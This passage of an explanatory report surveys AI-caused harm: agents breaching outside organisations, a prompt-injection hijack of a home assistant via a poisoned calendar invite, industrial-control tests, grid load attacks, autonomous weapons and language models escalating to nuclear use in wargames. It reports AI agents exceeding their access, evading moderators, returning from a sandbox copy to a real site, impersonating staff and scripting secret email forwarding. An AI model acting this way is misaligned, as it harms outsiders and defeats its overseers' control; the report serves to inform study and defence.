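The search for other cases soon revealed that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies in unauthorised ways in June 2026. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* lists them as the statistics service for Medicare (the national health insurance scheme), a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. One agent was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions.

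ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes this as hacking a national healthcare database. OpenAI says the agents reached no individual patient, medical or crime records. The damage was limited partly because the Medicare site they accessed publishes statistics. OpenAI did not find the activity until mid-August and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. If the site had held patient records, two months would have been more than enough time for them to spread.

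By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed security controls without authorization or affected the availability of a service, and in some doubtful cases, such as when nobody can tell whether the data was meant to be public. The count therefore does not mean that agents compromised 100 organisations. Some cases involved agents posting messages on other people's websites.

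The number may rise, because OpenAI is still working backwards through about 50 petabytes of records. The search uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI admitted its models in some cases "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Some agents therefore had more access than OpenAI now thinks they should have had, and did not need to bypass restrictions to get it.

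Outside researchers found some cases by looking at public websites. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Other agents requested a single page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, exposing someone's access key in a public log.

Agents set up their own message board on a German wiki. When moderators began deleting its pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers infer that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down, though the company had not disclosed the episode.

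These intrusions did much less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but they also show that an agent's mistakes can harm outsiders. OpenAI had nothing to gain from protecting the teacher's wiki, and the agents' tasks gave them no reason to avoid it. Infosecurity Magazine argues that agents are most likely to hack outsiders when the task is very hard, only the final answer counts, they have many tools, and the score doesn't include harm to others. On this view, an agent may attack an organisation that nobody chose as a target because hacking it looks like a shortcut to completing the task.

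### Other tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A misconfigured test is weak evidence that a model can escape confinement, because the people running it have left a way out. The model may also have been following its instructions and attacking systems it treated as part of the exercise, but the attack on the organisations was still real. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat controls designed to keep them in. AISI deliberately left its agents connected to the internet in the July exercise, during which one of them pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious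 code.

Agents in an outside experiment with a Google model also reached a real website. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the site of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark they were asking about. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they looked for administrator credentials and private records, and that some posed as Epoch staff.

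Epoch noticed and set up a test system and a message line to see what the agents would do. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to the test system and 487 messages to staff. When Trajectory moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

Trajectory says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything. However, the researchers had designed the task to be impossible and repeatedly forbidden the agents to stop, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

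On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reports. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), alleged Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

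That share measures effort rather than importance. The people chose the targets and decided when to go further, and the campaign would not have existed without them. Anthropic said the attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude's errors were one obstacle, since it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers also depended on a company that could see their activity and close their accounts.

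A much larger campaign began on 31 August 2026. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, traced it to a hacker who was probably a Russian speaker. The campaign targeted PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage their printers. Hundreds of agents compromised at least 440 installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half were in education, probably because schools are common PaperCut customers.

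The attacker entered the first real victim's system less than four hours after setting up the project. Once the full campaign started the next day, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. No security team could have seen the first attack and warned the second victim in time.

Getting in did not give the attacker everything, however. GreyNoise tracked how far the agents went at each installation.

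| What the attacker gained | Installations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 440 | 100% |
| Some passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Deeper system secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Administrator control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

Where the attacker gained full control, it took between five minutes and nearly two and a half hours. GreyNoise credits ordinary security measures with limiting the damage, and in at least one case a web firewall defeated the attack. But the attacker left many victims alone after the first entry, so the 3% partly reflects how many victims the attacker had pursued so far. GreyNoise could not tell whether data theft or extortion would follow. It worked with other firms to warn the victims.

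The agents did not fully obey the attacker either. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. A criminal who cannot confine an attack to the chosen victims may cause more harm than intended, even through a mistake as simple as a wrong address.

People still directed the operation. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes project files, recovered from the attacker's computers, that record the user's interruptions and the agents' progress and next ideas. The agents ran through OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes models anyone can download. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, no AI company could have cut off access to the model by closing an account, the way Anthropic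 could in the espionage case.

A smaller attack needed even less direction. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own targets after a single instruction from a person. Ordinary good security configuration protected its first targets, but the agent concluded that they were probably not vulnerable and started looking for more promising ones.

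### What models can complete in tests

Real attacks are a poor measure of ability, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Tests can count both successes and failures. In one such test, ExploitGym, at least one model has solved 700 of the 898 tasks. But each task is only one part of an attack, and a task counts as solved even if the model succeeds only once in many attempts.

AISI has tested whether models can complete a whole attack on simulated systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, before release and with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software that others would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

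These figures reflect both capability and propensity, because a run without a completed attack may mean that the model failed or that it never tried. The percentages are therefore a minimum for how often the models could complete the attack if told to. They are a weaker guide to success in the real world, where a company's staff may notice an intruder, as Hugging Face's did, and where customers use Astra with the filters on.

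### Ordinary security failures

A sceptic could say that most of these incidents resulted from bad security and had little to do with AI. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents used credentials that people had left in public. They also used a system at Modal, a cloud company, that one of its customers had left open. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer said that anyone on the internet could have run code there, and that Modal's platform was never compromised. A person quoted by Fortune said that almost anyone could get one of the access keys that agents used elsewhere, and that some holders guarded theirs badly. PaperCut had published a warning about its flaws four days before the campaign began.

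People also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November 2026, a run of disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes appear to have been a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

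The sceptic is right about many of the entry points, but not all. OpenAI reports that its agents also found and used previously unknown flaws, both in its own systems and on the way to Hugging Face's. Installing updates does not protect an organisation against flaws that its suppliers have not discovered.

AI agents can make even ordinary security weaknesses more dangerous by making them more likely to be found. A forgotten password may sit in a public file for years without doing harm, because few people have the patience to look for it and try it. Hundreds of agents can search continuously, whether or not the owner has anything valuable to take.

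Agents also leave less time to fix vulnerabilities. PaperCut published its warning on a Thursday, and the attacker started work the following Monday. An organisation that installed updates once a week might already have been too late.

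## Acting through buildings, factories and power grids

Some of the computers that an agent can reach run physical equipment, such as pumps, boilers and the circuit breakers of a power grid. Engineers call these computers and their networks industrial control systems. An AI may affect such equipment because the equipment's owner connected the two, or because someone broke in. Either way, the harm the AI can do depends heavily on limits that engineers built into the equipment, often long before anyone thought of connecting an AI.

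### How a control loop works

Most automatic equipment runs on a control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the change. Then the sensor measures again. In a simple version, the controller sets the valve in proportion to the error:

valve opening = K × (target − measured temperature)

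If K is 20% per degree, the target is 21°C and the room is at 18°C, the valve opens to 60%. At 20°C, the valve is only 20% open, so the heating decreases as the room approaches the target.

An AI can act on this control loop by changing the target and leaving the ordinary controller to operate the valve, or by replacing the controller and operating the valve itself. Changing the target is usually safer, because the controller can reject a target outside a fixed range.

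Engineers also add protections that work whatever the controller does. A boiler has a cut-out, a switch with its own sensor that stops the burner when the water gets too hot. A simple cut-out has no network connection and takes no instructions from the controller, so it stops the burner even if an AI has ordered full heat. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met. For example, an interlock stops a lift from moving while its doors are open.

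| Equipment | Sensor | Controller | Actuator | Separate protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heating | Thermometer | Thermostat | Valve | Cut-out that stops the burner |
| Power station | Frequency meter | Governor | Valve that feeds the turbine | Relay that disconnects the generator |
| Factory robot | Position sensors in the joints | Robot's computer | Motors | Gate switch that stops the robot when someone enters |

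These protections cover only the dangers their designers anticipated. In the example at the start of the report, a language model heats a medicine store instead of a meeting room. The boiler's cut-out would not trip, because the water never gets too hot, but the store would reach a temperature that is comfortable for people and too warm for many medicines. To prevent that, the owner would have to set a temperature limit for the room, since the boiler's manufacturer could not have known what would be stored there.

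A protection also has to be independent of whatever it protects against. A spring-loaded relief valve has no software for anyone to change, but many plants now use programmable computers for the safety functions that safety integrity levels rate. In 2017, attackers reached the safety computers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The computers shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. If the attackers had changed them unnoticed, the plant might have had no automatic defence against a dangerous command.

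### Google's data centres

Data centres need large cooling plants because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, who decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. In August 2018, Google announced that a newer version was controlling the equipment directly at several data centres.

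Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators had asked for autonomous control because carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system chose settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is more than a person could review carefully.

Each time, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The system dropped any option that broke a safety constraint or in which it had low confidence, then picked the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent that choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

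If the AI broke a constraint, the plant automatically went to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, which returned the plant to the fixed rules that run most automated buildings. This fallback was useful only if those rules were kept in working order.

The two lists of limits could both have failed to cover the same danger, but the potential physical harm was modest. Cold water and the air in a hall take time to warm up, and processors slow down and then switch off when they overheat. The most likely result of a serious mistake was therefore an interruption to Google's services.

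Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. One operator was surprised that the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Google had kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result. The figures come from the company that built the system. They compare energy per unit of cooling with past performance, so other changes at the sites could explain part of the improvement.

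### AI control in 2025 and 2026

Several firms now sell this kind of control to other owners. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which offers AI control of cooling plants. Trane, which makes heating and cooling equipment, has bought BrainBox AI, whose software adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings. Such systems generally learn to run one type of equipment and lack the general skills of a chatbot.

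Language models in buildings have mostly been household assistants. Google's *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* suggests a single command that sets a timer, starts the vacuum cleaner and plays music, and another that turns off all the lights. The owner no longer needs to learn a fixed phrase for each device, so the model has to work out which devices the owner means. The confusion between the medicine store and the meeting room could arise at this step.

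Grid operators have more reason to be cautious. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, is working to make AI in grid operations robust and verifiable when equipment fails or someone attacks it. The existence of that research suggests grid engineers do not yet take robustness or verifiability for granted.

It is hard to tell how widely AI is used to control buildings, factories and power grids. Stein could count software tools because developers publish them, but the owner of an office block has little reason to disclose what controls the heating. Sellers also use "AI" to describe anything from a trained neural network to a simple programmable timer.

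### The hijacked home assistant

WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes an August 2025 demonstration in which three Israeli security researchers hijacked a household assistant, Google's Gemini, in a Tel Aviv apartment. The assistant turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters on four windows and switched on a connected boiler, none of which the residents had requested. The researchers believe this was the first time a hack of a generative AI system had physical consequences.

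The three smart-home attacks were part of a set of 14. In others, Gemini started a video call, deleted calendar events or disclosed details of the user's email. The physical attacks drew the most attention, but a stolen email could easily do more harm than switching on a boiler.

Gemini could operate only the devices the residents had connected, and every action was one they might have requested on an ordinary day. The boiler's own protections would presumably have kept working, but they would not have helped much because the boiler was not faulty. Opening the shutters is also normally harmless, but it becomes a risk if the person who opened them is outside, checking whether anyone is home.

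The researchers had reported the flaws to Google in February. Andy Wen, who manages security for Google's office software, told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited them and such attacks were "exceedingly rare" in the real world. He also objected that the researchers had changed a default setting, but they replied that some of their attacks did not depend on it. Google brought forward new defences, including software that looks for hostile instructions and a requirement that users confirm more of the assistant's actions. Google says it has fixed the specific flaws (Android Authority, 2025).

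Having the resident confirm actions works well in a home as long as the assistant asks rarely. The resident will notice a request to open the shutters at midnight, but if the assistant also asks about every lamp, they will soon say yes to everything.

### Harmless devices in large numbers

A water heater that switches on at the wrong moment costs its owner a few cents, but a hundred thousand switching on in the same second strain the grid, which stores very little energy and has to match supply to demand continuously.

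Most generators on a grid spin in step with its frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and give up some of the energy of their motion, so the frequency drops. To begin with, it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = f × d / (2 × H)

Here f is the normal frequency and d is the extra demand as a share of the running generators' capacity. H is the grid's inertia, measured as the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply full output from their motion alone.

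On a European grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a 2% jump in demand makes the frequency fall by 0.125 hertz per second. At that rate, it would take eight seconds to drop from 50 hertz to 49, where automatic power cuts begin. The governors, which feed more steam or water to the turbines, respond within seconds and will probably stop the fall before then. If demand jumps by 30%, the frequency reaches 49 hertz in about half a second. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning parts, so a grid that relies on them has less inertia unless engineers provide a substitute.

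*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected appliances at once. In a small model grid, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. That took about 90,000 air conditioners at 1 kilowatt each, or 18,000 electric water heaters at 5 kilowatts each. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% increase, equivalent to 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some power lines. As those lines failed, their load moved to others, until 263 lines were out and 86% of demand went unmet.

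The first result depends on the size of the grid. On a grid with 100 gigawatts of demand, a 30% jump would take 30 million air conditioners. The Polish result is more worrying, because 210,000 air conditioners is about one for every 67 households.

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) argued that both simulations omitted protections that real grids have. When the frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect selected blocks of customers, sparing hospitals and other critical users. This load shedding happens before generators start disconnecting to avoid damage. The relays on power lines also allow a moderate overload for a while before disconnecting the line. Operators must also run the main grid so that it keeps working after losing any single generator or line.

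With these protections in a model of a real North American regional grid, the same attacks caused no blackout. The most powerful attacks, which used more than 8 million air conditioners, might still split the grid into separate islands or force it to cut off some customers to save the rest. Eight million is about 13 times the number of devices in Mirai, a network of 600,000 hijacked devices that attackers assembled in 2016. Huang and colleagues still consider these outcomes harmful, because each island is more vulnerable to the next failure and some customers lose power even when load shedding succeeds.

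Load shedding protects the grid best when a disturbance is spread evenly. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) confirmed on a 39-node test grid that an attacker who switches on devices everywhere at once almost always fails. An attacker who knows the grid's current condition did much better with fewer devices. This attacker was more realistic than the one in the more reassuring study, although the test grid was less realistic. The paper also proposes a change to load shedding that would reduce the attacker's chances.

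Other work suggests that dangerous combinations exist but are uncommon. Goodridge, Zocca and Lakshminarayana (2023), in *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks*, describe attacks that would set off a cascade as so rare that finding enough of them in simulation required a special sampling method. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) called this category of attack hypothetical at the time because too few powerful appliances were online, but predicted that this would change as their numbers grew. Operators can also pay for more safety margin. Route Fifty (2019) reports on algorithms that let a test grid withstand a 9% jump in demand for about 6% more in operating costs.

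All these studies assume an attacker who has broken into the appliances. A company whose assistant runs in millions of homes already has lawful control of those appliances, so its own error could have a similar effect. Suppose an assistant manages a million 7-kilowatt car chargers, and every copy starts charging at midnight because it calculates that electricity will be cheapest then. Demand would rise by 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

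A random delay in each charger prevents the sudden jump. Britain requires new home chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to such a signal. The same 7 gigawatts then arrives at about 12 megawatts per second, which the governors can follow much more easily. Like the cut-out on a boiler, the delay works whether the signal comes from a person, an AI or a thief, provided that nobody can turn it off remotely.

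### The power cut in Ukraine

Real attacks on power grids have mostly gone through their control systems. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers at around 30 substations. Investigators counted 225,000 customers who lost power. Soltan and colleagues give the figure as 225,000 people, but the number of people was probably higher, since one customer may be a whole household.

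The attackers also damaged the equipment that staff used to operate the breakers remotely, so the companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power returned within about one to six hours, but the companies were without some of their remote control for months.

No AI was involved, but the event shows why an intruder with full control of the screens may still do limited damage. Breakers are built to open and close, so opening them broke nothing, and closing them undid the immediate harm. The crews could reach every substation by road and knew how to work without the computers, and the attackers could not use their network access to stop them from operating the breakers by hand.

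The attack also hit the local networks that deliver electricity to customers, but the main grid stayed up. Huang and colleagues explain that recovery depends heavily on whether the main grid survives. Engineers can restore a local network from the main grid, but if the main grid goes down, they have to restart power stations in a careful sequence, which takes days.

Manual operation is a safeguard that companies can lose without noticing. A company that automates its substations saves money by employing fewer people to visit them. After ten years, it may still have breakers that can be closed by hand but hardly any staff who have done so in an emergency. The outage would also have lasted much longer if the attack had destroyed large transformers, since manufacturers build many of these to order.

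### Tests on a simulated industrial system

AISI has begun to test whether an AI could carry out such an attack on its own. It built a simulation called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete a test attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the control system. They never had a proper chance to try the industrial equipment, so their failure was poor evidence that they could not handle it.

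AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The April result was out of date within weeks, even though Anthropic had not released a new model in between.

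The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A real plant may also have relief valves and cut-outs that no command can reach, and crews who can take over by hand, as crews did in Ukraine. An AI that gains control of the screens can probably stop production, but it may still be unable to cause an explosion.

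However, many real systems are poorly defended. A small water company may have one person who looks after its computers among other duties, and some control equipment is decades old. Owners often hesitate to update it because that means stopping the pumps. Models have also improved since May, so the 3 in 10 is better read as an early result than as an upper limit.

### Robots

A building controller can only operate the equipment around it, while a robot can use the same arm for many tasks. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists control of robots and unauthorised payments as ways a model's false belief becomes an irreversible act.

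Factories worldwide use more than four million industrial robots. Most repeat a fixed sequence, such as welding the same seam, and would gain little from a language model. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Newer AI models can turn a spoken request and a camera image into robot arm movements, and companies are testing humanoid robots on jobs such as moving boxes. These robots are much more flexible than a welding arm, but slower and less dependable at any single job.

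Physical limits constrain robots more than they constrain programs. A program can copy itself to a thousand computers in minutes, but someone has to build, charge and repair each robot. A robot bolted to the floor can't harm anyone beyond its reach. Many industrial arms stand behind fences with gate switches, and those that share space with people usually have limits on speed and force.

Mass and speed limit the damage a collision can do. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second carries about 80 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a person walking at the same pace. A two-tonne car at 54 kilometres per hour carries 225,000 joules, nearly 3,000 times as much. But even a slow humanoid can injure someone badly if it is holding something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil.

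Stopping a robot safely is also harder than stopping a boiler. A boiler cools down and is safe once its burner is off. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby, and a self-driving car that stops suddenly may be in the middle of a motorway. Designers therefore have to decide what the machine should do when something goes wrong, and they can make the wrong choice.

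In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the taxi misjudged what had happened and dragged her about six metres as it tried to do so. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because every one would have made the same mistake.

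## Acting through weapons and military decisions

A weapon hurts people when it works as intended, unlike a factory robot or a driverless taxi, which hurts people only when something goes wrong. Engineers therefore can't give a weapon a safety cut-out that blocks every harmful action, as they can with a boiler. The danger is that the weapon attacks the wrong people, or attacks when there should be no attack at all.

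An AI can play four roles in an attack, which differ in who can still refuse and how much time they have.

| Role | What the AI's output changes | Who can still refuse | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence | What officers believe | Analysts, targeting staff, the commander | Often days for a planned strike |
| Recommending targets | Whom or what officers consider attacking | The officer who approves the target | Seconds to days |
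| Selecting and engaging targets | What the weapon hits | A supervisor, if there is one and the radio link works | Seconds, or none |
| Advising on escalation or nuclear use | Which options a leader considers | The leader, and the people who carry out the order | Weeks in a slow crisis, minutes after a missile warning |

### Analysing intelligence

Armed forces collect more photographs and intercepted messages than their staff can examine. If an AI summarises this material, officers base later decisions on its summaries, even though the AI itself attacks nothing. Several people may review a planned strike, and any of them can object, but they may all miss the same mistake if they rely on the same summary. For example, if the summary labels a school "barracks", reviewers who see only that label have no reason to question it.

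AI could also catch targeting mistakes. In 2026, the Pentagon began investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports no finding that AI contributed to the strike, but it says several targeting experts hope more AI will help fix targeting problems, for example by automatically comparing each target with public maps. That check would work only if the maps were independent of the original intelligence. If both relied on the same outdated survey, the comparison would miss the error.

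### Recommending targets

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cites Lavender and The Gospel, two systems that journalists say the Israeli army used to help identify targets in Gaza. People decide whether to attack, so neither system is an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, anonymous Israeli officers told the magazine +972 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person. The army disputed this and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking information. If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, and 20 seconds was too short to catch most of these errors.

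The more targets an AI system proposes, the less time a human reviewer has for each. An officer who reviews proposals for ten hours a day has six minutes for each of 100 proposals, but 36 seconds for each of 1,000. Hiring nine more officers would restore the six minutes, but a military may not want to do that if it bought the system to save staff time. The AI might also make more mistakes in total than the analysts it replaces, even if it is more accurate. If the analysts proposed 100 targets a day with a 4% error rate and the AI proposes 1,000 with a 2% error rate, the number of wrong proposals rises from 4 to 20 a day.

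The Pentagon expects AI to take a larger part in these decisions. In April 2026, it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the new text describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Instead of waiting for an officer's approval, an attack would then go ahead unless someone objected in time, so a distracted officer would no longer prevent it.

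A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the passage about monitoring, because that passage is in a chapter on the future. In the same document, the Pentagon also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

### Selecting and engaging targets

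The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. That person can refuse to launch it, but there may be nobody who can stop the attack after launch.

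Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Because it looks for radar signals, it is unlikely to attack a person on foot. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to recognise and attack targets without contact with an operator. A weapon that recognises objects in camera images could in principle attack anything its software mistakes for a target, so its scope of action is wider than the Harpy's.

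A drone's autonomy also depends on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In 2023, its chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. That requirement is a permission in the sense used earlier, and an army under pressure could drop it without building a new drone.

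Supervision also depends on the radio link. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could keep flying towards their targets after losing the signal. Such drones are much harder to stop by jamming, but an operator who notices a mistake after the signal fails can't call them back.

Even with a working communications link, a supervisor may have too little time to review each attack. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, each of which waits ten seconds for an objection before attacking. If five drones find targets at once, the supervisor has two seconds for each.

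A decision can also go out of date before the weapon acts on it. In an example from Just Security, an officer sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may be carrying out the officer's decision or making a new one. The Pentagon's definition doesn't settle which. If their attack violates the laws of war, it is unclear whether the officer is responsible.

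### The case for military autonomy

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that some attacks are too fast for people to stop. A missile that comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship at 900 metres per second reaches it in 30 seconds. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* cites May 2026 Senate testimony by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He said an interceptor in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys.

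Destroying an incoming missile kills nobody directly, so a defensive system can tolerate more false alarms than one that attacks people. Defensive systems can still make fatal mistakes. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. A space-based interceptor with 90 seconds to act might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite, and the country that launched the rocket might treat this as an act of war.

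Supporters also claim that AI will make attacks more precise. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon predicts that AI will improve targeting and quickly compare information from several sources. An army could also program a machine to wait where a frightened soldier would fire, because the machine has no life to protect. But a drone can strike within a metre of its aim point and still hit the wrong house. Although better guidance reduces the harm to people near the target, it doesn't protect someone whom an analyst or an AI has wrongly identified as the target. Armed forces rarely publish the error rates that would show whether AI identifies targets better than people do.

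Finally, a country may fear losing to an opponent with faster machines. In its doctrine, the Pentagon says it may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. Any one army may be right that it needs such systems, but if both sides adopt them, each has less time to correct a mistake. Two opposing automated forces are also tightly coupled, because one side's mistaken shot can trigger the other's automatic reply.

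### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI that advises a leader in a crisis could affect far more people than any drone, even though it fires no weapons itself. Researchers have studied what such advice might look like by having language models play the leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

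In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models in longer crises between two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

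The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
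| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model had only 14 chances to reach each level, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent a misunderstanding or technical failure. The opponent could see the action but not that it was a mistake. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen a drastic action, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

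GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may act very differently when it has one turn left to avoid losing.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

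### Why a game is not a command chain

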